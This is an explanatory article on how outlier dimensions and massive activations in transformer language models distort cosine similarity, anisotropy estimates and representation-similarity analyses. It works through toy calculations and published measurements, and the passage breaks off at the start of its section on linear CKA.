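# How outlier dimensions distort interpretability and representation-similarity analyses of neural networks

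## What outlier dimensions are and why sums of squares are sensitive to them

An outlier dimension is a coordinate in a neural network's internal vectors whose mean or variance is far larger than that of the other coordinates. Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer represents each piece of text as a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers, and in many models a few coordinates hold values tens to thousands of times larger than a typical entry.

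Such coordinates can distort both interpretability research, which studies what a network represents and how it computes its output, and representation-similarity analysis, which compares the vectors that two networks, or two layers of one network, produce for the same inputs. Both use formulas that add up squares or products over all coordinates, such as those for lengths, angles, distances and reconstruction errors. An entry ten times as large as its neighbours adds a hundred times as much to a sum of squares, so one coordinate can supply most of the total. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that one to three coordinates often dominate the standard similarity measures in language models of that period. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the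 middle layers of the ten models they examined.

### Hidden states, the residual stream and normalization

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector of d numbers, which a stack of layers then revises in sequence. The vector for one token at one layer is called the hidden state, or activation vector. Google's BERT-base (2018) and the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 both have d = 768, and Meta's LLaMA2-7B (2023) has d = 4,096.

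A layer does not replace the hidden state. It computes an update and adds it:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Fₗ(hₗ₋₁)

Here hₗ is the hidden state after layer l, and Fₗ stands for the layer's two blocks: an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. The running sum is called the residual stream. Because layers only add to it, a large number that one layer writes into a coordinate stays there until a later layer writes a number of the opposite sign. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced this pattern in the Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. One or two early blocks write the extreme values, the middle blocks typically contribute a hundred to a thousand times less to the same coordinates, and one or a few blocks near the end cancel the extreme values. A researcher who inspects only the final layer of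 such a model can therefore miss an outlier that is present in most of its layers.

Transformers also contain normalization steps, which keep numbers in a workable range during training. In the version called LayerNorm, the network takes the d numbers of one hidden state, subtracts their mean μ, divides by their standard deviation σ, and then rescales and shifts each coordinate i:

yᵢ = γᵢ · (xᵢ − μ) / σ + βᵢ

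LayerNorm includes a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. Each coordinate has its own learned scaling factor γᵢ and bias βᵢ, which are the same for every token. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean and rescales the vector to length √d.

Where a model applies normalization affects its outliers. BERT normalizes the output of each layer, so a coordinate with an unusually large γ or β is large for nearly every token. Most newer models normalize only the input to each block, so nothing limits the values in the residual stream itself. With d = 4,096, RMSNorm gives each block a vector of length 64, and no coordinate can exceed that. But a residual-stream entry in the thousands takes up nearly all of that length and pushes the other coordinates towards zero.

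### Variance, principal components and a toy example

The hidden states of many tokens at one layer form a cloud of points in d-dimensional space. The variance of a coordinate is the average squared distance of its values from their mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. The total variance is the sum of the variances of all d coordinates. Centering subtracts each coordinate's mean, which moves the cloud's mean to the origin without changing the cloud's shape.

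The first principal component, PC1, is the direction along which the data vary most. It can be a single coordinate axis or a mixture of several. Each further principal component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the earlier ones. If PC1 holds a large share of the total variance, a method that minimizes squared error can achieve most of its error reduction by fitting the variation along PC1.

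A single outlier dimension can account for most of the variance in a representation. Suppose that hidden states have 768 independent coordinates, of which 767 have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the last has mean 100 and standard deviation 30. After centering, the 767 ordinary coordinates have a total variance of 767, and the outlier has a variance of 30² = 900. The outlier therefore accounts for 900 / 1,667, or 54%, of the total variance, and the first principal component points along it.

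Without centering, the outlier's share is even larger. Its average square is 100² + 30² = 10,900, which is 93% of the vector's average squared length. The outlier also contributes 1,800 of the expected squared distance of 3,334 between two random tokens. The expected dot product of two random tokens (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates) is 10,000, and all of it comes from the outlier because the other coordinates average out to zero.

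### Offsets, variance and massive activations

The toy coordinate has both a large mean and a large spread. Papers often use one name for both properties, and sometimes also for a third, in which a coordinate has ordinary values at most tokens and enormous values at a few. The rows below vary the toy example to show that the three have different effects. In each row, 767 coordinates keep mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and only the last coordinate changes.

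| Last coordinate | Share of the raw sum of squares | Share of variance after centering |
|---|---|---|
| Constant offset: mean 100, standard deviation 1 | 93% | 0.1% |
| Large variance: mean 0, standard deviation 30 | 54% | 54% |
| Massive activation: 2,000 at one token in a thousand, mean 0 and standard deviation 1 elsewhere | 84% | 84% |

Centering removes a constant offset completely but does almost nothing about the other two. Timkey and van Schijndel distinguished the effects of offset and variance on similarity scores. A large but nearly constant coordinate pushes every pair of tokens towards high similarity, but the differences between pairs still come from the rest of the vector. A coordinate with mean near zero and huge variance leaves the average similarity unchanged but determines which pairs look similar. Their clearest example of an offset is dimension 667 in the final layer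 of XLNet, a 2019 language model. Its mean activation is 180, while the other coordinates average −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

Several detection rules look for coordinates that are extreme at most tokens. In *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020) identified the coordinates with the largest and smallest values in each vector. In BERT-base, dimension 557 held the minimum in 96.6% of vectors. In RoBERTa-base, a retrained variant of BERT, dimension 588 held the maximum in every vector and dimension 77 held the minimum in 88%. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) used a rule that suits larger models. They ranked the absolute values of all activations in a layer over 50,000 text samples and counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median fell within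 the top 1%. In the last layer, this gave 4 outliers for OPT-13B and 36 for Pythia-12B, which has 5,120 coordinates. Rare spikes barely affect a median, so the rule cannot detect a massive activation that occurs at only a few tokens.

*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva et al., 2021) identifies outlier dimensions from weights instead of activations. For each layer, it computes the mean and standard deviation of the output LayerNorm's scaling factors γ, and separately of its biases β. It flags a coordinate when both its γ and its β lie at least three standard deviations from their respective means, and calls the coordinate an outlier if it is flagged in at least half of the layers. BERT-base has two such coordinates, 308 and 381. The rule requires no text. When the paper checked it on a Wikipedia corpus, up to 95% of the tokens had abnormally large activations at the flagged positions. Because β shifts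 a coordinate and γ scales it, the rule tends to select coordinates with both a large offset and a large variance, like the one in the toy example.

The thresholds vary between models. Kovaleva and colleagues accepted coordinates that met the rule in a third of the layers for BERT-large, the deepest model in their study, and lowered the threshold to two standard deviations for RoBERTa. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, noted that the definition was not entirely formal and added a functional test, which keeps only coordinates whose removal reduces accuracy on a language-inference benchmark at least five times more. The rule also does not transfer directly to GPT-2, whose layers end with a feed-forward transformation instead of a LayerNorm.

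Different rules for finding outlier dimensions pick out some of the same coordinates, which suggests that these are properties of the network and not of the chosen threshold. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the attention weights connect to each coordinate of the residual stream and marked those more than four standard deviations above the mean. This method, which does not use LayerNorm, again picked out dimensions 308 and 381 in BERT-base and 588 in RoBERTa.

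*Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff, 2023) applies the usual rule for variance, which counts a coordinate as an outlier if its variance is at least five times the average over all coordinates. The most variable coordinate had an average variance of about 3,512 in GPT-2 and 4.87 in BERT, so the toy example's 900 falls between the two. With 768 coordinates, one that just meets the threshold holds only 5/768 of the total variance, about 0.65%, so being an outlier under this rule does not by itself mean that a coordinate dominates the total.

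A massive activation is a very large value at a particular coordinate and token, so the rule for identifying one must apply to single values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) requires a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the hidden states. In LLaMA2-7B, the paper found at most four such values among some 40,000 activations. All four were in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first period or line break. Across 100 different texts, the largest value averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. A massive activation is thus nearly constant across texts at its own position, but it creates huge variance between tokens within a text.

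Sun, Chen and colleagues also tested whether massive activations are the same as outlier dimensions. They applied an older criterion for outlier dimensions, which requires a coordinate to be large at a sizeable fraction of tokens and layers. They found 10 such coordinates in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which had a massive activation.

That separation does not hold in every model. According to *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), the extreme values in Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 3 and the Pythia research models appear in every token's vector, so Luo and colleagues would call them outliers, while the newer literature calls them massive activations. Delisle and Tan saw the effect of this difference when they dropped the first position of each text from the data. The share of variance along PC1 fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B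 but stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) offers two measures for telling the cases apart. The fixed-dimension ratio is the largest mean absolute activation of any coordinate divided by the median across coordinates. Start-token concentration is the top coordinate's magnitude at the first token divided by its magnitude over all tokens. An ordinary transformer with 290 million parameters had a ratio of 28.3 and a concentration of 1.01. Its top coordinate was therefore about as large at the first token as elsewhere, which makes it an outlier dimension in the older sense, although the paper discusses it as a massive activation.

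### How large the values get

Published measurements cover open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect. Reported values for five of them run from 180 to above 15,000:

| Model | Reported value | Where | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | mean of 180 | one coordinate, final layer | Timkey and van Schijndel |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 (median 0.4) | first token only | Sun, Chen and colleagues |
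| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 (median 0.2) | first token, first period or line break | Sun, Chen and colleagues |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 (median 0.3) | first token, punctuation, words such as "and" | Sun, Chen and colleagues |
| LLaMA2-70B | above 15,000 | first token, punctuation, some words | Sun, Chen and colleagues |

Two newer models differ even more sharply. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) reported maxima near 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, against 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Llama 3 8B does have massive activations, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues include it among the models in which they located the blocks that create and cancel them. But Li and Subramani collected hidden states at the words they wanted to study, so their Llama figure probably leaves out the start-of-text token, where Llama's extreme values occur. The 30 to 40 describes ordinary words in Llama,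 whereas in Qwen the outlier is already present on ordinary words.

Within a model family, larger models tend to have larger extreme activations. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* documents this for Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, though the pattern does not hold between LLaMA2 7B and 13B. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) describe activations in Gemma 3 that exceed 65,536, the ceiling of the 16-bit number format in which many people run such models. The computation then returns infinities, so they had to use 32-bit numbers to study the model. The same survey found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B, although its predecessor OLMo-7B had them. Neither size nor the transformer design alone determines whether a model has massive activations, so a researcher has to check each model at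 the layer and token positions in question.

### What alignment with a coordinate changes

An outlier dimension is basis-aligned, meaning it lies along a single coordinate, but it can still distort most of the measures in this field that ignore the choice of axes.

A rotation turns all the hidden states together without changing their arrangement relative to one another. It multiplies every vector by a matrix R with RᵀR equal to the identity, so the dot product of two rotated vectors is (Rx)·(Ry) = xᵀRᵀRy = x·y. Lengths and distances don't change either, because they are square roots of dot products, and cosine similarity is a dot product divided by two lengths. Squared reconstruction error is a squared distance. Linear CKA (centered kernel alignment), a score from 0 to 1 for how alike two sets of representations are, depends only on the dot products between the centered vectors within each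 set. An outlier therefore distorts all of these measures by the same amount whichever way it points.

Rotating the toy example can spread its outlier direction evenly over all 768 coordinates. Every coordinate then has a mean of about 3.6 (up to sign) and a variance of 1 + 899/768, or 2.17. The five-times-average rule therefore flags no coordinate, and none stands out in a plot of the activations. But the total variance is still 1,667, and PC1 still accounts for 54% of it.

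Alignment makes the outlier easy to find and lets simple repairs work. Standardization, which divides each coordinate by its own standard deviation, cuts the outlier's share of the toy variance from 54% to 1/768. In the rotated version, standardization divides every coordinate by 1.47 and leaves PC1's share at 54%. Reducing that share requires a method that first finds the direction, such as removing PC1 or whitening. Subtracting the mean works equally well in both versions, because the mean rotates with the data.

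Real outliers can involve more than one coordinate. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the affected coordinates spike together and keep almost fixed ratios to each other. The LLaMA2-7B figures fit this pattern. The four largest magnitudes are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, and the ratio within both the first pair and the second pair is about 1.7. So the dominant direction in that model is a mixture of only two of the 4,096 coordinates, and per-coordinate repairs can still correct both.

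The cause of these outlier coordinates is unsettled. Puccetti and colleagues link them to the skewed frequency of tokens in training data, Luo and colleagues to position embeddings, and Sun, Chen and colleagues to attention sinks, which are tokens that attract most of the attention regardless of their content. The optimizer may explain why the outliers align with individual coordinates. Adam, the standard training algorithm, keeps a separate running average of gradients for each coordinate, and *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that computing these averages in a rotated basis nearly eliminates the outliers. In a small matrix-fitting experiment, *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) found that a rotation changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size, but changed plain gradient descent's solution only by rounding error.

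## How one to five dimensions take over cosine similarity

Cosine similarity scores two vectors by the angle between them. The score is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Researchers have used it to measure how similar a model's representations of two words are, how much a word's hidden state changes with its context, and which layers reflect word meaning best. Dividing by the lengths of both vectors removes differences in overall size between tokens but not differences in size between coordinates, so an outlier dimension stays just as large relative to the others.

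### The contribution of each coordinate

For two hidden states u and v with d coordinates,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (|u| |v|)

The dot product is a sum over coordinates, so the whole score is too. Timkey and van Schijndel call each term the contribution of dimension i:

CCᵢ(u, v) = uᵢvᵢ / (|u| |v|)

They average each contribution over many random pairs of tokens. The d averages sum to the average cosine similarity of random pairs, which is their estimate of anisotropy. Each dimension's share is its average divided by this total. With 768 dimensions, an even split would give each one 0.13%.

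The average contribution also has a simple form. Let û be u divided by its own length. If the two tokens are independent, the expected value of ûᵢv̂ᵢ is the product of two equal expected values:

E[CCᵢ] = (E[ûᵢ])²

A dimension's contribution to the average cosine similarity depends on the mean of its length-normalized coordinate, not on the variance. The contributions add up to the squared length of the mean normalized vector. The average cosine similarity therefore measures how far the cloud of tokens is from the origin, and does not by itself describe the cloud's shape.

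### The toy example before and after centering

In the toy example from the previous section, the outlier (mean 100, standard deviation 30) adds about 10,000 to the dot product of two random tokens. The 767 ordinary coordinates add a random amount with a standard deviation of √767, or about 28. If both tokens have exactly 100 in the outlier coordinate, each has a length of about 104, and their cosine similarity is 10,000 / 10,767 = 0.93. With the outlier's spread included, the average over random pairs is about 0.90. The ordinary coordinates typically shift the score by only 0.003, even if they hold everything the model represents about the two words.

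Centering subtracts 100 from the outlier coordinate, and the average score falls to zero. The space is now isotropic by the usual measure, but individual scores are hardly more informative. Two tokens that both lie 30 above the outlier's mean score 900 / 1,667 = 0.54. If one lies 30 above and the other 30 below, they score −0.54. The ordinary coordinates now shift the score by about 0.02, so its sign depends almost entirely on whether the two tokens fall on the same side of the outlier's mean. Across random pairs, the outlier accounts for more than 99% of the variance in the scores.

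A constant offset still lets the ordinary coordinates determine which pairs look similar, as the previous section noted, but it compresses the scores. Suppose the outlier equals c for every token, and let a and b be the remaining parts of the two vectors. When c is much larger than the lengths of a and b,

cos(u, v) ≈ 1 − |a − b|² / (2c²)

Scores still differ according to the squared distance between the remaining parts, but dividing that distance by 2c² makes the differences very small. With c = 100, the scores of random pairs in the toy example have a standard deviation of about 0.004, compared with 0.036 without the offset.

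Real outliers often have both a large mean and a high variance, and the two interact. If a coordinate has mean m and two tokens deviate from it by δ and δ′, the product of their values is m² + m(δ + δ′) + δδ′. The middle term multiplies the deviations by the mean, so a coordinate with a large mean can affect how token pairs rank by similarity more than its variance alone would suggest.

### Measurements in four English models

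Timkey and van Schijndel applied the decomposition to BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, which all have 768 coordinates and 12 layers, plus an input layer. The models read about 85,000 tokens from random English Wikipedia articles, in sequences of 128. The averages are over 500,000 random pairs. For comparison, the experiment also included Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that assign each word a single fixed vector, here with 300 coordinates.

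A high average contribution doesn't show which dimensions decide the ranking of pairs, so they ran a second test. They removed the dimensions with the largest contributions, recomputed the cosine similarity of every pair, and correlated the new scores with the original ones. The squared correlation, r², is the proportion of variation in the original scores that the remaining dimensions predict. In the centered toy example, removing the outlier gives an r² below 0.01.

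| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share of largest dimension | Share of top three | r² with one removed | r² with three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 80.9% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.370 | 68.6% | 69.6% | 0.213 | 0.214 |
| RoBERTa, layer 11 | 0.696 | 66.6% | 94.9% | 0.591 | 0.319 |
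| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 97.8% | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 7.7% | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 29.6% | 0.987 | 0.954 |

XLNet is the most extreme case, with one dimension accounting for over 99% of the expected cosine similarity in layers 10 and 11. In layer 12, similarities computed from the other 767 dimensions explain less than 3% of the variation in the original scores. Removing a single dimension has nearly the same effect in BERT's layer 11. In these layers, deleting one dimension from each vector would largely change which token pairs rank as most similar.

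GPT-2 shows why the two tests can disagree. In layer 12, the largest dimension supplies three quarters of the average similarity, but removing it leaves an r² of 0.82, so it mostly adds a constant offset. Removing the next two dimensions as well cuts r² to 0.23. In layer 11, three dimensions contribute almost equally, and deleting one changes little because the other two remain. A check that deletes only the largest dimension would therefore miss the distortion in GPT-2.

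The depth at which a few dimensions come to dominate cosine similarity varies by model. With one dimension removed, r² is at least 0.81 in every model's input layer. In XLNet it stays above 0.98 up to layer 4 and then falls to 0.48 by layer 6, while in RoBERTa it is already 0.51 in the first layer.

The paper also tested removing five dimensions, but the published values for removing three and five are identical to three decimal places in every layer of every transformer. This would be surprising if they were calculated separately, so the evidence is firmer for one to three dimensions than for five.

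A shared offset doesn't affect Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two vectors, because subtracting the vectors cancels it. In BERT's layer 12, distances computed without the most variable dimension match the original distances with an r² of 0.99, while cosine similarity computed without its largest contributor matches the original with an r² of only 0.21. But distances are still sensitive to variance, and in GPT-2's layer 9, removing the three most variable dimensions leaves an r² of 0.002. The published distance results for RoBERTa and XLNet are identical to the cosine results in every row, so only the BERT and GPT-2 figures count as separate evidence.

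The dominant dimensions respond to a narrow set of features. Timkey and van Schijndel plotted their values and found that tokens at the first position and full stops often form their own groups. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two tokens at the first position have an average similarity above 0.99, whatever the words are. For tokens at other positions, the average is 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa. In these layers, a high cosine similarity can simply mean that both tokens came first in their texts. They also found that the dimensions that dominate similarity do not dominate the model's predictions to the same degree.

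### Earlier conclusions that depended on a few coordinates

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) compared BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an earlier recurrent language model. He took words that appear in at least five different contexts in a collection of sentence pairs and measured the average cosine similarity between random words at each layer. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to nearly 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh concluded that contextual representations occupy a narrow cone in every layer after the input, and that this was inherent to adding context, or at least a by-product of it.

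Ethayarajh noted as an exception that BERT's next-to-last layer is much more anisotropic than its last. In Timkey and van Schijndel's figures, the average cosine similarity falls from 0.506 in layer 11 to 0.370 in layer 12, while the largest dimension's contribution falls from 0.45 to 0.25. The combined contribution of the other 767 dimensions rises from about 0.06 to 0.12. The drop between the two layers therefore comes from one dimension, and without that dimension the last layer would be the more anisotropic of the two.

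Ethayarajh also concluded that upper layers produce more context-specific representations. The evidence was self-similarity, the average cosine similarity between a word's representations in different contexts. To adjust for anisotropy, Ethayarajh subtracted the average cosine similarity between random words. The adjusted score fell with depth in all three models, and in GPT-2's last layer the representations looked almost maximally context-specific.

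Subtracting the similarity of random words doesn't fully correct for an offset, because the offset also compresses the differences between scores. Suppose the outlier in the toy example is constant at 100, and half of the variance in the ordinary coordinates depends only on which word appears. The cosine similarity is then 0.929 between random words and 0.964 between occurrences of the same word. The adjusted self-similarity is 0.036, compared with 0.5 in the ordinary coordinates alone. A layer with a larger offset would therefore look more context-specific even if nothing else had changed.

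The paper's third measure has the same weakness. Ethayarajh computed how much of the variance in a word's occurrences a single direction explains, then subtracted the corresponding figure for random words. The result was below 5% in every layer, and Ethayarajh took this as evidence that no fixed vector could replace contextual ones. In the toy example, the same calculation gives 3.6%, even though the word's fixed component makes up half of the ordinary variance. The real proportion may well be small, but this measure cannot show that when there is a large offset.

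Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the self-similarity measurement after removing the five dimensions that contributed most in each layer. The average similarity of random tokens did not exceed 0.25 in any layer of any model, and occurrences of the same word were clearly more alike than random words at all depths. With the full vectors, that difference had nearly disappeared in the later layers of GPT-2 and XLNet.

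Much of the apparent loss of word meaning in late layers came from using cosine similarity to measure it. Earlier studies had found that cosine similarities from the last layers of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet had little or no correlation with human ratings of word similarity. After the same simple postprocessing correction, the later layers matched the ratings about as well as the middle ones or better.

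The outliers explain why late layers seemed to treat the same word and random words alike, but word identity may still become harder to read in deeper layers. Li and Subramani tested 25 models without cosine similarity, training classifiers to recover a word's lexeme, the dictionary word behind forms such as "walk" and "walked", from the hidden state. In English, accuracy began between 0.8 and 1.0 and fell with depth in every family of models, most steeply in encoders such as BERT. In Turkish it fell from 0.95 to 0.25. The same classifiers trained on random labels, one for each word form, did almost as well, so much of the early accuracy may reflect memorized word forms. Li and Subramani add that predicting lexemes involves far more categories than predicting grammatical features, which could account for part of the decline.

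### Multilingual models

Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023) applied the decomposition to whole sentences in *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*. They averaged the hidden states of each sentence's tokens into one vector and compared random pairs of sentences. They tested XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa; mBERT, the multilingual version of BERT; and a multilingual Sentence-BERT (S-BERT), made by training XLM-R further to produce useful sentence vectors. They used Tatoeba, a collection of sentences with translations, for layer 8 and Wikipedia sentences in six languages for the last layer.

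| Model | Layer 8: average cosine | Layer 8: largest contributions | Last layer: average cosine | Last layer: largest contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 0.92 | 0.77, 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.89, 0.09 |
| mBERT | 0.73 | 0.39, 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.03, 0.02 |
| Multilingual S-BERT | 0.35 | 0.22, 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.01, 0.003 |

These contributions are absolute amounts. In XLM-R's layer 8, dimension 588 contributes 0.77 of the 0.92 cosine similarity, or 84%. Dimension 588 also stands out in RoBERTa-base. In S-BERT, it is still the largest contributor in layer 8, where its mean has shrunk from −15.2 to −6.8, but it is no longer an outlier in the last layer. Hämmerl and colleagues suggest that S-BERT's extra training may affect later layers first.

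Averaging over tokens increases an offset's effect on cosine similarity, because a constant coordinate keeps its value while the ordinary coordinates partly cancel out. If the toy outlier is constant at 100, two random tokens have a cosine similarity of 0.93, while two averages of 20 independent tokens have a similarity of 0.996. Sentence vectors from a model with a large offset should therefore be even more similar to each other than its token vectors are, which fits XLM-R's average similarity of 0.99.

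XLM-R shows no visible difference between languages, with average last-layer cosine similarities between 0.995 and 0.997 for Arabic, English, Spanish, Sundanese, Swahili and Turkish. The averages vary more in the two less extreme models, mBERT and S-BERT. In mBERT, they range from 0.49 for English to 0.69 for Swahili. In S-BERT, English and Turkish are both at 0.17 and Swahili is at 0.59. Languages with less training data are generally more anisotropic, which Hämmerl and colleagues connect with the theory that infrequent tokens drive anisotropy. Sundanese is an exception, since it had less training data than Swahili but is less anisotropic in both models. A fixed similarity threshold, such as one for deciding whether two sentences match, would behave differently in each language.

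The last layer of mBERT is an exception to the pattern in English models. Its average cosine similarity is 0.61, but the seven dimensions that meet the outlier rule contribute only about 0.10 in total. Most of its anisotropy is spread over many dimensions, so removing a few would change little. Hämmerl and colleagues conclude that outlier dimensions are only one way to produce anisotropy.

### Whether anisotropy is inherent to transformers

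Timkey and van Schijndel called anisotropy an artifact of cosine similarity's sensitivity to a few outlier dimensions, not a property of the whole space. Two other lines of work describe anisotropy differently.

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, accept that most vectors fall within a narrow cone but argue that isotropy exists locally. They found isolated clusters and low-dimensional surfaces in the space. Average cosine similarity can therefore be high overall even when vectors are evenly spread within each cluster. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (2021) concludes from this that transformers may already use their space well. According to Hämmerl and colleagues, its experiments added training terms that push vectors apart, but this did not consistently improve results on standard language tasks.

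Representations can be locally isotropic even when a few dimensions dominate cosine similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the values of many dominant dimensions had two peaks, one of which came from a specific token or position. A dimension with two peaks splits the representations into two groups along one axis, and each group can be fairly isotropic once its mean is subtracted. The outlier dimensions could therefore produce some of the clusters, although neither paper tested this directly.

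The other line of work holds that the transformer architecture itself produces anisotropy. A common competing explanation is that training pushes rare words in a shared direction. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tested this in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, using models that read characters or bytes and so have no rare vocabulary items. All of them had substantial average cosine similarity in at least one layer, and the models that both read and predicted only characters or bytes seemed to have even more. Speech transformers averaged at least 0.2 in every layer. Most vision transformers were anisotropic in some layers, though two had low averages throughout. Most convolutional image networks were close to isotropic.

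To look for a cause, Godey and colleagues studied the attention block, which computes a query vector and a key vector for each token. The dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how strongly the first attends to the second. The researchers fed random embeddings to an untrained block with BERT's settings, adding the same random vector to every embedding. The outputs were slightly more alike than the inputs at every size of the added vector. As that vector grew, attention became sharper, meaning that it went to fewer tokens. They then followed a retrained BERT through its saved training stages. The average query and the average key drifted towards the same direction in early layers and towards opposite directions in the last ones, and attention sharpened overall. They interpret this to mean that training favors sharp attention and that a shared drift is an easy way to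 get it.

None of this shows how many coordinates carry the drift. Godey and colleagues measured average cosine similarity and the length of the mean vector. Neither measure changes under rotation, so neither can distinguish a shift along one coordinate from an equal shift spread over 768. Attention might well produce an offset that the optimizer then concentrates in a few coordinates, in which case both accounts would be correct.

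To test whether drift explains anisotropy, they correlated the length of the mean vector with average cosine similarity across the layers of each model. They found no significant relation in GPT-2, some speech models or most convolutional networks. This doesn't rule out drift, because average cosine similarity equals the squared length of the mean of the normalized vectors, while the length of the mean of the raw vectors also depends on the overall scale of a layer. The correlation can therefore be absent even when an offset causes all of the anisotropy.

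Anisotropy also arises in models without self-attention. Ethayarajh found it in ELMo, and *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.9999 for the raw internal states of Mamba-130M, a language model that replaces attention with a running state. The paper quotes about 0.99 for averaged BERT vectors. The angles between vectors are about ten times smaller at 0.9999 than at 0.99, so similarity scores barely distinguish the vectors. Researchers are still studying the cause. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (ICML 2026) follows the geometry through the training stages of EuroBERT, Pythia and SmolLM2.

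The evidence supports the outlier account well for the late layers of four English models and for XLM-R, but the account doesn't hold for every layer or model. mBERT's last layer is one exception. Even in the English models, removing five dimensions left average cosine similarities of up to 0.25 in some layers, well above Word2Vec's 0.13.

### Measurements on newer models

Few studies have measured how much a few dimensions contribute to cosine similarity in current language models, and most recent figures are averages over whole vectors, which cannot show this. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) sampled the hidden states of target words in several Llama models. In all of them, average similarity rose sharply at the second layer and then fell. Massive activations appear at a similar depth, when one or two early blocks write them into the residual stream. But in Llama they occur mainly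 at the first token, and the study measured words inside sentences, so the connection is unproven.

*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared six recent large models and found that the input embeddings of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, were about 60 times more anisotropic than those of the next most anisotropic model. Input embeddings are the fixed vectors a model assigns to tokens before its first layer, so this figure does not describe the hidden states.

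More data is available on sentence-embedding models, which developers usually train specifically for similarity comparisons. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) found that sentence vectors taken directly from DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, had extremely high average similarity, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 for Sentence-BERT models. This gap is similar to the one between XLM-R and its S-BERT descendant. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) examined newer embedding models that take a task instruction along with the text. Their isotropy varied with the task, and the paper argues that the best level may vary too, so a high average similarity is not always a defect.

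*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a few coordinates still matter. In embedding models whose vectors crowd together, the measures that outperformed cosine similarity limit the influence of any single large coordinate, for example by comparing ranks or summing absolute differences.

For general-purpose language models, the best available clues come from measurements of variance and size. Li and Subramani counted how many principal components explain 90% or 95% of the variance at each layer. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, the number fell to very few in the middle layers and recovered only at the end, and the drop coincided with unusually large outliers. In BERT, Gemma, Llama and OLMo-2, the decline was gradual. Cosine similarity should therefore be least reliable in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia.

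A rough calculation for Qwen2.5-1.5B shows how severe the effect could be. Its hidden states have 1,536 coordinates, and its largest middle-layer values are near 8,000. If a token has one such value and its other coordinates have a typical magnitude of 10, the outlier supplies 99.8% of the vector's squared length. Any two such tokens with the outlier in the same coordinate and with the same sign have a cosine similarity above 0.99, even if all their other coordinates have opposite signs.

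## How high-variance directions dominate CKA and representational similarity analysis

Cosine similarity multiplies matching coordinates, so it only works within one representation. Coordinate 40 of one model has no counterpart in another, and the models may have different numbers of coordinates. Researchers who compare layers or models therefore run the same inputs through both, measure how close each pair of inputs is in each representation, and score how well the two sets of measurements agree. The two most common methods are centered kernel alignment (CKA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA). Both compare tables of these pairwise measurements, whose entries are already sums of products or squares, so an outlier dimension can affect their scores even more than it affects cosine similarity.

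### Linear CKA and its principal components

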